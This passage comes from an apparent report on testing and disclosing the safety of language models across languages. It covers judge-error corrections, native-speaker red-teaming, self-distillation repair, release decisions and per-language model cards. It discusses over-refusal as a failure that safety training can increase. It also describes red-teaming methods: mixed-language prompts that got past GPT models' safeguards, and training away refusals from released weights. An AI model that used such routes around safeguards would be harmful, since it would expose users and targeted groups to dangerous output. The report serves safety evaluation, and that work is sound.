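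$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Assuming a specificity of 98%, the observed 6% corresponds to a true rate of $0.04 / 0.48$, or about 8.3%, if the judge catches only half of the unsafe answers, as it did with the first model in Japanese. If it catches 95%, the true rate is $0.04 / 0.93$, or about 4.3%. The same 12 flagged answers can therefore correspond to true rates that differ by a factor of about two. The correction also widens the interval for the weaker judge from 3.5%–10.2% to roughly 3%–17%, before accounting for uncertainty in the sensitivity.

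If a judge misses more unsafe answers in one language than in another, it can make a model look safer in the first language even when it isn't. Suppose 8% of the model's answers are unsafe in both English and Hausa, and the judge catches 95% of the unsafe answers in English but only 50% in Hausa. If it also wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in each language, the measured unsafe rate will be about 9.4% in English and 5.8% in Hausa. The developer would wrongly conclude that its model is safer in Hausa.

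The correction depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is hard to estimate without many unsafe answers to check. Even the 81 unsafe answers in the Japanese test only narrow it to between about 40% and 61%. The formula also gives a negative number if the observed rate is below 2% and the specificity is 98%, because false alarms alone would produce a higher rate than the one observed. At such low rates, people have to read the answers.

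The rate of unsafe answers depends on whether unintelligible answers are included in the total. Suppose 80 of the 200 Hausa answers are gibberish and 12 are unsafe. The unsafe answers are then 6% of all answers but 10% of the intelligible ones. The first figure measures how often the current model produces something harmful. The second better indicates what may happen if someone trains an adapter to improve the model's Hausa without doing any safety work. Readers can calculate both rates if the developer publishes all three counts.

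### The figures to publish for each language

The table gives a minimum set, with invented results for Hausa. It includes counts as well as percentages so that others can recalculate the rates, since a model's rank can depend on which prompts are included.

| Figure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Number and origin of prompts | 200 harmful and 100 harmless, translated from English, with every translation checked by a native speaker; 100 harmful, written in Hausa |
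| Unsafe answers to translated prompts | 12 of 200 (6%; interval 3.5–10.2%) |
| Unsafe answers to the same prompts in English | 4 of 200 (2%; interval 0.8–5.0%) |
| Unsafe answers by harm | Self-harm 6 of 40, incitement 3 of 40, fraud 2 of 40, weapons 1 of 40, sexual content 0 of 40 |
| Unsafe answers to native prompts | 10 of 100 (10%; interval 5.5–17.4%) |
| Over-refusal | 18 of 100 harmless prompts; 5 of 100 in English |
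| Unintelligible or off-topic answers | 30 of 200 translated harmful prompts; 12 of 100 harmless ones |
| Answers in another language | 32 of 400 |
| Who judged, and how well they agreed | Two native speakers read every answer and agreed on 360 of 400 |

If a machine judged the answers, the last row should give its sensitivity and specificity in Hausa and the number of answers people checked to estimate them.

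A developer that published only the 6% figure would leave out most of what a Hausa-speaking clinic needs to know. Half of the unsafe answers to translated prompts concern self-harm. The model also gives no usable answer to 30 of the 100 harmless questions, refusing 18 and producing nonsense for 12.

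## Red-teaming with native speakers and acting on the results before release

A fixed test finds only the failures its writers thought to look for. In red-teaming, native speakers try whatever they like, follow up on the model's answers and report what goes wrong. Because they deliberately look for failures, their results don't show how common those failures are, so developers need both methods.

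Models are a poor substitute for people in identifying local dangers. When Azime and colleagues tried several models for writing country-specific scenarios, the models had limited up-to-date knowledge of the countries, and their safeguards sometimes stopped them from writing about sensitive topics. For its Aya red-teaming data, released in 2024, Cohere Labs had speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino, write roughly 900 harmful prompts per language. The speakers labelled each harm as global, meaning people almost anywhere would recognise it, or local, meaning it depends on a particular culture or history. A developer can use these labels to check whether its model handles local harms worse than global ones.

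Native speakers can also test a model with the language they use every day. Many people mix two languages in one sentence, which Lemofouet and colleagues point out is normal in much of Africa. They cite a study in which mixed-language prompts got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 67% of the time and those of GPT-4 40% of the time. Both models are old, and the researchers mixed the languages deliberately, so we can't use these figures to predict what happens in ordinary chat. Still, a speaker who types as she would to her sister may find in minutes a weakness that a test written only in Hausa would miss. The same goes for dialects and slang.

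Long conversations are the other big gap in fixed tests, because a script can't react to what the model has just said. That is probably part of why Marx and Dunaiski's native speakers drew more harmful answers than the machine-translated conversations did.

### An open competition and a panel of experts

The GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, ran an open competition with Zindi, an African data-science platform, in March and April 2026. The GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports that 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave. After checking, 4,216 tests remained, a third of them in Swahili and just over a fifth in Hausa. *Final Scores Are Live*, by the organiser meganomaly (2026), counts 18 African languages as well as mixed-language prompts. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* treats the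 eight most common languages as the full list, although their shares add up to only 95%.

About one attempt in ten made it into the benchmark, but this doesn't measure how often attempts succeeded, because the organisers removed thousands of duplicates and scored only one final submission from each participant or team. They also published no results for individual models, as tech.africa notes. Developers can try the benchmark's 4,216 entries on their own models, including about 325 on unsafe medical advice, but the benchmark doesn't show which models are safest.

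Google's Amplify Initiative recruited 155 people from Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda for their expertise. They included physicians, teachers, religious leaders and bankers, and they wrote 8,091 queries likely to draw unsafe answers, an average of about 52 each (*Amplify Initiative*, 2025).

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) used a subset of these experts' English queries, but the experts did not write the benchmark itself. GPT-5 turned each query into rules for how a model should respond, two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated everything into African languages. Four volunteers, one each for Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, checked 20 examples apiece. An automatic quality filter then removed 290 of the 388 Igbo test examples and all of the Tumbuka ones.

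The experts chose the dangers, but machines produced the African-language text. That may be good enough for testing whether a guard model can apply a rule. A developer who wants to know what happens when a nurse in Kano asks about a medicine should have a nurse from there write the test question.

### Recruiting, paying and protecting participants

An open competition mostly reaches people who already use a data-science platform. They may be good at getting round safeguards but know little about which medical mistakes can kill. A panel of experts may recognise those mistakes but be less skilled at getting round safeguards, and neither group is likely to include a market trader with a cheap phone. For Hausa, a developer might recruit a nurse, a teacher, a trader and a few people who have tested models, from both Niger and Nigeria. Women should be well represented, as they were among the Amplify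 experts (54%), because some dangers mainly affect them.

Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) offered $5,000 in prizes, divided among the top five entries, so most participants earned nothing. Prizes cost the organiser little, but they don't reward someone who spends a week testing a model in Akan and finds that it performs well, a result the developer also needs. They can also encourage participants to pad their submissions. Four days after the challenge opened, meganomaly (2026) announced in *Scoring Update* that there would be stricter checks on whether the model in question could plausibly have given the reported answers, and that duplicates would no longer raise a score. For about the same money, a developer could pay 12 speakers $30 an hour for 15 hours each ($5,400), whatever they found.

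Red-teaming can be distressing. Azime and colleagues warned participants about the kinds of content they might see, obtained signed consent, and provided safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support. They paid more than the average daily wage in each country. They also had a model write the harmful prompts, partly so people would spend less time with such material. Red-teamers write their own prompts, so they need at least as much protection, including the right to refuse a topic without losing pay.

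A tester who asks a model about separatism or homosexuality could face legal danger if a transcript with her name on it leaks, so the developer should store names separately from conversations. It should also leave test questions about weapons to specialists and never ask anyone to produce sexual material about children, which is illegal to create in many countries whatever the purpose.

### Briefing people on harms

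It is better for a developer to describe a danger and let participants choose the words than to give them 50 English prompts to translate, which would produce another fixed test. For example, the developer might ask a nurse to find out whether the model would give a mother dangerous advice about a baby with a fever. The Amplify experts worked similarly. Each stayed within a field they knew, such as health or politics, and labelled their queries by topic, by type of problem (misinformation, for instance) and by any sensitive characteristic, such as age or tribe.

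In Singapore's regional red-teaming challenge in late 2024, the country's media and technology regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence asked participants from nine Asian countries to test four models for cultural stereotypes, in English and in their own languages. Focusing on one kind of harm makes findings from different countries easier to compare, but it leaves out others, such as bad medical advice. A developer preparing a release should cover several harms and give participants part of each session to test whatever worries them. It should also ask them to report needless refusals and nonsense, which people looking for harmful answers tend to ignore.

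Zindi's rules required participants to submit every prompt in its original language and in English. The English version lets outsiders audit a finding, but the developer should judge the original, because the translation may lose what made the prompt harmful.

### Turning submissions into findings

The Zindi challenge organisers had 42,329 submissions to check, so they relied on automated screening. Software removed incomplete entries and near-duplicates. Two open-weight models, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, scored the rest, and Claude Sonnet resolved cases where their scores disagreed. The organisers then reran each prompt and kept it only if the model reliably repeated the harmful behaviour.

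Machine judges are a weak point here because the harms most worth finding are the ones that outsiders and their models miss. Azime and colleagues also found in early trials that some judge models' safeguards blocked them from grading unsafe material. A developer with a few hundred findings can avoid these risks by having two other speakers read each conversation in full and someone with the relevant training check the medical or legal claims.

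A public benchmark can sensibly require failures to be repeatable, but a developer deciding whether to release a model should also count those that occur only sometimes. Suppose a model responds to a suicidal user by encouraging suicide in two runs out of ten. A benchmark might drop the prompt as unreliable, but at that rate a service that handled 1,000 such conversations would give about 200 dangerous answers. The developer should record how often each failure recurs and keep rare failures in the results if they are severe.

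Severity should be a separate grade, based on how bad the result could be, whether the victim could undo it, and how much the model's answer adds to what people can already find easily. Native speakers should help assign it, because an outsider may grade a phrase as a mild insult when people in the region remember it from a massacre. If the graders disagree, the developer can use the higher grade until somebody explains why it is wrong.

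### What repair can achieve

Before the weights are released, the developer can fix every copy of the model, so it should first try to repair any severe fault. The obvious method is to train the model on safe answers written in the language, but people who can write them may be hard to find. Lemofouet and colleagues review less demanding methods, including some that edit a small part of the model without further training.

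A promising alternative uses the model as its own teacher. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, start with two copies of the same model. The student copy sees a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher copy sees that request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The teacher usually recognises the danger, because the model's safety tuning works better in English. Training then makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's at every step of the answer, by reducing

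$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \tilde{w}_t \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, x^{*}, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request in Bengali, $x^{*}$ is its English version, $c$ is the instruction, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two copies give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge.

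The weight $\tilde{w}_t$ sets how much each token counts in training. Before rescaling, it is the teacher's certainty multiplied by the probability that the student gives to tokens other than the teacher's first choice. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's choice a 20% chance, the weight is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. If the student gives it a 95% chance, the weight is 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the student would depart from a confident teacher, such as the opening words of a refusal.

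The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested in those languages and six others. The table shows how often two open-weight models failed on 315 harmful prompts, before and after the version of training in which the student writes the practice answers.

| Language | In the training data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4% → 1.3% | 12.7% → 3.8% |
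| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% → 2.2% | 22.2% → 3.8% |
| Korean | No | 17.5% → 1.3% | 13.3% → 2.2% |
| Thai | No | 10.8% → 1.9% | 9.5% → 1.9% |
| Javanese | No | 39.4% → 5.1% | 19.7% → 16.8% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5% → 4.1% | 94.9% → 67.6% |

The Llama results are impressive, especially in Swahili, which was not in the training data. In Qwen, the repair carried over well to Korean and Thai but barely to Javanese, where failures fell only from 62 to 53. A developer therefore can't assume that a repair will work in a language left out of its training data, even if the same method worked in another model.

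Qwen's Swahili figure includes invalid answers, because the study counts unintelligible or irrelevant answers as failures. After the repair, 6.7% of its Swahili answers were unsafe and 61.0% were invalid. In one example from the study, the repaired model's English reasoning identified the danger, but its Swahili answer was nonsense. Such an answer is less dangerous than a usable harmful one, but it doesn't help a Swahili speaker. The study gives this breakdown only for the repaired models, so it doesn't show how much the repair reduced unsafe answers.

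GPT-4o graded the answers. Five people checked a sample and agreed with its grades more than 97% of the time, but they read machine translations of the answers into English. Someone who reads Swahili or Javanese should check the original answers before a developer relies on a similar result.

The method takes little computing time for models of this size. One pass through the training data took 2.1 hours on a single high-end graphics processor for Llama and 3.0 hours for Qwen, about two to three times as long as ordinary training on safe answers. It also avoids the cost of producing those answers, which Qin and colleagues estimate at $650, or $1,200 for methods that need both a safe and an unsafe answer to each request. But it still needs accurate translations of every request, and it can only transfer safe behavior that the model already has in English. *AfriGuard* could supply some of the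 requests, since its training set has about 950 prompts in each of ten African languages, with English versions.

### When repair makes something else worse

The same study shows that other repairs can do harm. Asking Llama to check its own answers cut its failure rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 14.3% but raised it in Thai from 10.8% to 42.5%. Ordinary training on safe answers reduced Llama's average failure rate but lowered its score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2% to 17.7%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Self-distillation left that score almost unchanged.

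A knowledge test doesn't measure over-refusal, though. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their teacher model may sometimes refuse too much, and a student model trained to imitate it could do the same. The clearest evidence that repair can raise over-refusal is still the Hausa experiment described earlier, in which safety training more than doubled the share of harmless questions the model refused.

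Other attempts had mixed results. Azime and colleagues trained two small models on their African data, and both became better at properly refusing requests that they had previously failed to help with only because their answers were poor. Adding explicit safety labels to the training helped one model but made the other behave worse, even in English. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a project that trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 percentage points until the researchers filtered out o1-mini's ambiguous refusals.

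After a repair, the developer should therefore retest every language it tested before, using both harmful and harmless prompts. It should also keep perhaps half of the red team's findings out of the training data and ask the speakers to try to cause the same harm again in new words, treating the repair as failed if they succeed.

### If the fault remains

The developer then has to add a guard model, drop the language from its list, delay the release or release with a warning. The choice depends on who would be hurt and whether the measure would reach them. The table covers a case in which repair has failed in Hausa.

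| Finding | Who is harmed | Defensible decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model writes persuasive incitement against a neighbouring group | People who may never use the model | Delay the weights |
| It calls a poisonous product safe, in fluent Hausa | Users and their families | Delay, unless the developer can remove the behaviour another way |
| It sometimes repeats an insulting stereotype | Users and the group insulted | Release with a specific warning |
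| Most of its answers are unintelligible | Users who expected help | Remove Hausa from the supported list and say why |

A guard model is a reasonable addition if the developer has tested it in Hausa and expects deployers to use it. It can't be the only safeguard against deliberate misuse, because anyone running the model can choose not to use it.

**Withdrawing the language** from the supported list makes sense when the model can't write it properly. In Azime and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 8.4 out of 100 for writing quality in ten African languages, as scored by a machine judge, compared with 74.1 in English. Listing those languages as supported would encourage people to rely on answers they could hardly read. But withdrawal is a poor response when the model writes fluent incitement, because it wouldn't stop the model from writing it.

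**Delay** has the greatest downside because it keeps the model from speakers of every language, including those in which it works well. It is justified when the harm is severe and more work has a fair chance of reducing it. In the meantime, the developer can keep some control by offering the model only through its own servers. It should decide in advance what result would allow the release to go ahead, since otherwise it may release the model because of commercial pressure.

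Holding back a new model may protect nobody if other open-weight models already write incitement in Hausa. The developer can check by having the same speakers test those models for the same harms. If the new model gives no extra help, the case for a long delay is much weaker. This argument works less well for bad advice, since a patient who trusts a new and more fluent model may never have used the older ones.

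A warning can be enough when the people at risk are likely to read it and can act on it. A deployer that learns about a stereotype can test for it or filter it out. But someone who wants to turn a village against its neighbours will take a warning as a reason to use the model, and the neighbours will probably never see it. Other companies' safeguards may not stop what the model writes from spreading. Olofsson recalls that before Kenya's 2022 elections, Facebook approved test advertisements in Swahili that called for ethnic violence.

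Fixing the failures that red-teaming finds doesn't fully prevent misuse. A skilled person with the weights can train away a model's refusals, in English as well as in Hausa. But many people who might misuse a model lack the skill or patience to do that, and the fixes also protect ordinary users who might get a dangerous answer by accident. If a model could give serious help with mass violence once its refusals were removed, the developer should not release the weights until it has dealt with the underlying ability.

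The speakers who found the problem should have a say in this decision. Even if the developer makes the final decision, it can ask them for a recommendation, record any disagreement and tell them what it did.

### What to publish and what to hold back

The organisers of the Zindi challenge let anyone use its data, even commercially, under an open licence. A small team adapting a model for Yoruba can therefore run tests it could not have afforded to create. But somebody looking for prompts that reliably cause harm also gets a ready-made collection.

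A developer's own findings call for more caution, because they may be new and specific to the model it is about to release. It can safely publish the languages and harms covered, the number and background of the participants, the hours they worked, the number of findings at each level of severity, and which findings it fixed. These details help a clinic or an auditor judge how thorough the testing was. The developer should withhold the exact prompts, the harmful answers and any explanation of why an attack works, at least for severe faults. It can be more open about bad advice, because a warning that the model's output describes a particular poisonous product as safe protects people and is of little use to an attacker.

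If a developer says it fixed 40 severe faults but withholds the details, outsiders can't check the claim. The developer can give the full record, under an agreement, to an independent tester or a government safety institute with staff who speak the language. People who adapt the model may also need some of the record because they could reintroduce a fault, and makers of guard models may need it to help block one. Participants should agree to this sharing before testing starts, and the developer should remove their names and any other personal details from the conversations before sharing them.

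## Writing down what was covered, tested and left untested

After testing and repair, a developer knows which languages it tuned the model in, which it tested and what went wrong in each, but others know this only if the developer writes it down. Researchers in language technology worked out much of what such a record needs before chatbots were common. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, asked dataset makers to describe whose language a dataset contains, in which variety, and who labelled it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2019), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a short document giving a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people, since an average can hide poor results for one group. Bender had also long urged researchers to name the language they study, advice now known as the Bender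 rule, because papers were presenting findings about English as findings about language in general. A company makes the same mistake when it tests a model only in English and then calls it safe without naming the language.

Some developers of multilingual models documented language coverage early. The model card in *Aya Model* (2024) states that the model was trained on 101 languages and refers readers to two sections of the paper for the work on safety, toxicity and bias. In 2025, Peppin and colleagues recommended that policymakers encourage all developers to report which languages each model family supports and how well it performs in each. They noted that governments could then run their own tests in the languages a developer claims to support. They also recommended checking published reports to see whether each language has safety measures.

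### What developers report

Uppadhyay and colleagues did something close to that check. Besides auditing benchmarks, they read the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, of which 15 were open-weight and eight closed. Each release earned one point for every "yes" to five questions:

1. Does the developer disclose which languages were in the training data?
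2. Does it report results on any multilingual benchmark?
3. Does it list the languages it tested?
4. Does it name a method for detecting contamination, meaning test questions that leaked into the training data?
5. Does it report what that method found?

Open-weight releases averaged 2.47 points and closed ones 0.75. Developers' documents disclosed the training languages for nine of the 15 open-weight releases and none of the eight closed ones. Eight of the 23 releases came with no multilingual benchmark results.

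None of the five questions behind these scores covers safety, so a developer could earn all five points without publishing any results on harmful requests outside English. The researchers counted safety results separately and found multilingual ones for only four releases: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are closed, and Cohere's Command A and Tiny Aya, which have open weights. Open-weight developers, who led on the five questions, reported multilingual safety results for two of their 15 releases, while closed-model developers reported them for two of eight.

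The count is too low by at least one, because the audit included Llama 3, for which Meta published safety results by language. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has a table showing how much Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, changed the largest Llama 3 model's rates of unsafe answers and needless refusals in each of the eight languages Meta named as supported. The paper also charts rates for English and for other languages. The auditors may have missed these results or decided that a test of a guard model did not count. Experts looking for this evidence did not credit it, so a clinic manager has little chance of finding it in a long technical report.

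Meta's table is also hard to use because it gives percentage changes rather than rates. With the guard model checking both prompts and answers, unsafe answers fell by 86% in English and 48% in Italian. If the model had started at 10% in English and 2% in Italian, it would end at 1.4% and about 1%, so English would still be less safe despite its much larger improvement. Needless refusals rose by 102% in English and 29% in Italian, but the table doesn't show whether the English rate doubled from 1% or from 20%, which would be far worse.

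With Llama 3 added, at least five of the 23 releases came with some multilingual safety results. That is still a small minority.

### Three releases compared

Developers can mean very different things by the number of languages they announce. The table lists the claim separately from the work behind it for Tiny Aya, Google's Gemma 4 31B and the older Llama 3.1.

| Release | Languages claimed | Languages tuned | Languages tested for safety | Safety results by language |
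| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny Aya Global (2026) | 70 | 67 named | All supported languages during development, ten in the final public test | Ten |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | "Over 140" at the top of the card, "35+" further down | 35+, if "out-of-the-box support" means tuning | Not named beside the result, "minimal policy violations" | None beside that statement |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Eight | Eight | Eight | Eight, as changes under a guard model |

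Tiny Aya is a family of 3.35-billion-parameter models small enough to run on a phone. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, give by far the fullest account of the three. They claim to cover 70 languages, but they name 67 in their list, test open-ended writing in 66, publish safety results for only ten and measure over-refusal only in English. Of the ten African languages on the list, only Swahili has published safety results.

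Cohere evidently knows more than it has published, because its team tracked scores on an internal safety benchmark across all supported languages during development. It may have good reason to keep the prompts private, but that doesn't justify withholding the scores. If it published 57 more rows of results, even with a warning that the test was rough, Hausa and Amharic speakers could look up safety information that is now unavailable outside the company.

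Google's claim for the previous generation, Gemma 3, was vaguer still, because Google announced more than 140 languages without specifying which. When Salamanca and colleagues, at a rival laboratory, compared Tiny Aya with Gemma 3, they saw that Gemma did badly in some languages. They suspected that Google had not meant to cover those languages, but could not be sure. Buyers would have the same difficulty working out whether the model is meant for Welsh or Wolof.

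Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker* covers a version of Tiny Aya trained to reason in English before answering. It lists English and 44 other languages as having reasoning data, and more than 20 as having only other instruction data. A developer could use one sentence to break down a model's total language count in the same way for safety data.

### A disclosure with one row per language

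The next table shows what a developer might publish for an imaginary model. **All the figures are invented.** The English row is for comparison. The other rows show a language with strong results, one with weak results and one that nobody tested.

| Language | Safety tuning | Test prompts | Native review | Unsafe responses (95% interval) | Over-refusal | Not tested | Version and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
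| English | 40,000 examples | 200 harmful, 100 harmless | Two speakers read every answer | 4 of 200, 2% (0.8–5.0%) | 5 of 100 | Long conversations | 1.0, June 2026 |
| Swahili | 6,000 examples, half written by speakers | The same 300, translated | Two speakers checked every prompt and answer | 6 of 200, 3% (1.4–6.4%) | 7 of 100 | Long conversations, mixed Swahili and English | 1.0, June 2026 |
| Hausa | 300 machine-translated examples | The same 300, translated | Two speakers checked every prompt and answer | 36 of 200, 18% (13.3–23.9%) | 21 of 100 | Medical advice, long conversations, mixed Hausa and English | 1.0, June 2026 |
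| Tigrinya and all languages not listed | None | None | None | Unknown | Unknown | Everything | 1.0, June 2026 |

The Swahili and English intervals overlap heavily, so the test gives no good reason to think the model is less safe in Swahili than in English. The model does clearly worse in Hausa, where it gives both more dangerous answers and more needless refusals, so making it refuse more often would not solve the problem.

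The developer should put a few plain sentences under the table for anyone who won't interpret an interval. For Hausa, it might write:

> In our tests, the model gave harmful answers to almost one in five harmful requests in Hausa. It did worst on requests about self-harm, so we advise against using it for crisis support. We have not checked its medical advice in Hausa.

The tuning column matters most for languages with no results. Salamanca and colleagues found that their models were safest in languages that had their own tuning data, and concluded that a model needs examples of safe answers in Swahili to become safe in Swahili. A buyer who sees no tuning and no test for Tigrinya has reason to expect unsafe answers in that language. If the column showed 5,000 good examples, the buyer could be a little more hopeful but would still need a test.

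A developer can also show whether training carries over to languages left out of the training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* marks 16 such languages with a dagger in its results and reports over-refusal separately for each language. Readers can then tell whether a low rate is for a language used in training, which affects what they can predict about untested languages.

The version belongs in every row because models in one family can differ. Besides the Global model, Cohere released three versions of Tiny Aya specialised by region. On the same safety test, the lowest rate of safe answers in any of the ten languages was 87.0% for the Global version and 77.5% for Earth, the version Cohere describes as strongest for Africa and West Asia. A Kenyan clinic that chose Earth on the strength of the Global figures would be relying on the wrong results. (Earth's lowest rate need not be in Swahili,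 which is one more reason to publish the whole row for each version.)

Many people will also run a compressed copy of the model that fits on a phone. Salamanca and colleagues found that compression tended to lower the quality of open-ended answers more in languages with less text on the web. A developer that distributes compressed copies should state which copy it tested for safety.

A date is useful because people keep learning about a model after its release. Cohere (2026) reported in July, four months after the Tiny Aya report, that projects using the model had found that its safety behaviour shifted dramatically when prompts mixed languages. Someone who had read only the March results would not know this. The developer should add such findings to the row and leave the original figures visible, so that a deployer who chose the model in April can see what has changed.

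The "Not tested" column helps keep readers from mistaking a good score on one kind of harm for a good score on all of them. For example, a nurse reading the Hausa row can see that nobody checked the medical advice. The column can't list every possible danger, but it should include any that the developer considered but left out of testing, and any that ordinary users are likely to encounter.

The last row, "All languages not listed", is accurate, but a Tigrinya speaker may not realise that it includes her. The developer should name the untested languages it knows the model can write, starting with those the model writes most fluently. A small university lab that tested only English could meet its duty to disclose by filling in two rows.

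### How a true statement can mislead

An average can hide wide variation. Salamanca and colleagues tested Tiny Aya's safety with the translated harmful prompts published by Deng and colleagues, and ran the same test on several other small open-weight models. The table adds the unsafe share, calculated by subtracting the safe and invalid (unintelligible or irrelevant) shares from 100%.

| Model | Safe answers, average of ten languages | Swahili: safe | Swahili: invalid | Swahili: unsafe |
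| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny Aya Global | 91% | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89% | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 2% | 91% | 7% |

Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 have practically the same average, yet Qwen3.5 gave unsafe answers twice as often in Swahili. Qwen3-4B has the lowest average of the four models because it failed almost completely in Swahili, but it had a higher rate of safe answers than Tiny Aya in nine of the ten languages. A Korean or Italian speaker choosing between those two by their averages would have picked Tiny Aya, which did slightly worse in her language.

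The two Qwen rows show why one figure per language isn't enough either. Safe answers in Swahili rose from 2% in Qwen3-4B to 54% in its successor, but unsafe answers also rose, from 7% to 28%. Alibaba could truthfully report only the first change, and a critic only the second. Both figures probably rose because the older model could hardly answer in Swahili at all, while the newer one answers well enough to be both useful and dangerous. Readers need all three figures to see this.

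Cohere's tests may favor its own model, Tiny Aya. The judge was Command A, which had also produced some of Tiny Aya's training data by combining answers from several other models. Salamanca and colleagues chose it because it reflects Cohere's safety priorities. A judge that helped produce a model's training data will tend to score that model's answers higher, so a disclosure should report the judge as well as the score. This bias alone is unlikely to explain the large differences in Swahili, but it might explain a gap of two or three points in another language.

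Publishing results for each language also lets readers catch mistakes that a summary would hide. Cohere's Tiny Aya report gives another small model, SmolLM3, an average of 36.4% in its summary table, but the language-by-language figures average about 49%. The model's lowest score is 27.0% in one table and zero, for Bengali, in the other, so at least one table must be wrong.

A low overall rate can hide a concentrated problem even when every language does fairly well. *HealMed* (2026) tested closed models on medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused 16 of 3,600 questions, or 0.44%. Eight of those refusals were in Zulu, six were in Swahili, and two were in the other seven languages combined. These numbers are small, and refusal rates of 2% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili are no great obstacle to users, but an overall rate of dangerous advice can hide the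 same kind of concentration.

The claim that a model was "evaluated in N languages" is weaker than it sounds because it omits what was tested. Salamanca and colleagues report that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and evaluated it in 65, using six benchmarks. A reader could easily take "evaluated in 65 languages" as a claim about safety, even though a developer could make it after testing only school mathematics or translation. Developers can prevent this misreading by giving the number of languages separately for each kind of test. For Tiny Aya, an accurate statement would be "writing tested in 66 languages, safety in ten, over-refusal in one".

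Developers should state the size of the performance gap between languages, because numbers are easier to check than words like "balanced". Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base* describes the model as having a strong and balanced representation of more than 70 languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that Tiny Aya was strongly skewed towards the languages with the most resources and did worse in those with few or moderate resources. That study measured grasp of language, not safety, and Cohere's own tests of other tasks showed smaller gaps between languages than its competitors had. Both findings can be true, because a model can be balanced compared with other small models and still have a large gap between languages.

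Readers can easily mistake a missing safety result for a good one. Tiny Aya writes Hausa well. A machine judge gave its open-ended answers 83 out of 100 in Hausa and 92 in English, while Qwen3.5-4B got 56 in Hausa. The safety table has no Hausa row, but someone who saw those scores and then read that Tiny Aya was the safest model in its class might overlook this and assume the claim covered Hausa. They may be right, since Cohere tuned the model in Hausa and tracked its safety internally, but the published results can't confirm it.

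Failing to report whether a language was tested does more harm when the developer also makes others responsible for safety. Meta's terms for Llama 4, for instance, make those who extend the model to unlisted languages responsible for its safety in them. They need to know whether Meta tested a language and found problems or never tested it, and they can't tell which from a blank table entry.

Blanket warnings give readers little information. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta warned that the models might still produce harmful content, particularly in languages beyond English. This is honest and better than nothing, but it applies equally to French, which Meta tested, and to Tigrinya, which it did not list, so a reader can't use it to choose between languages or decide where to test first. Even a very short statement can be more useful if the developer is frank about a specific limit. For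 example, according to Uppadhyay and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China, described it as "very English centric".

Finally, nearly all of this documentation is in English. A Hausa speaker in Niger who went to school in French may be unable to read an English warning about the model's Hausa. Developers could translate each language's row and the sentences beneath it into that language, instead of a whole 50-page report. For the invented Hausa example, that is fewer than 80 words. The native speakers who reviewed the answers can do this in an hour and will know which phrases readers would misunderstand. The developer should not use the model to translate the warning, because its Hausa is unreliable.

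### Warning people who never read a model card

Even a perfect model card in Tigrinya would not reach the patient with the discharge sheet. She or a nephew opened an app, and she may not know which model it uses. A warning has to reach her during the conversation or through someone she already listens to.

Developers can train some of this information into the model itself. In the final round of training, Cohere trained Tiny Aya Global on its own name and the list of languages it supports. A developer could also train a model on which languages nobody has tested for safety, so that it adds a warning when someone asks about a dose in Tigrinya. Because this training is part of the weights, it also works when someone runs the model on a laptop without a deployer.

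If the model writes the warning itself, it has to do so in the languages it handles worst, and a garbled warning may be worse than none. It is safer to train the model to repeat one or two fixed sentences written by a native speaker. The developer should then check that the sentences appear when they should, and warn anyone who adapts the model that further training may erase them.

An app can show a notice more reliably than a model can generate one, so the developer should publish the disclosure table in a form that software can read, with a short written and recorded notice for each language. The app can then look up the user's language and display or play the notice. The recording matters for people who speak a language but don't read it, which is common where schools teach in another one. The app should ask users to choose their language from a menu, because automatic detection is unreliable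 for some languages. The tool Cohere used to check whether models answered in the right language did not recognise every language in its tests.

The same notices can be reused for different models. A sentence in Tigrinya saying that nobody has tested a program's medical advice in Tigrinya can accompany any model for which that is true. A safety institute or a charity could commission the wording once, in 100 languages, and let every developer copy it. Not knowing anyone who speaks one of those languages would then be no excuse for leaving it out.

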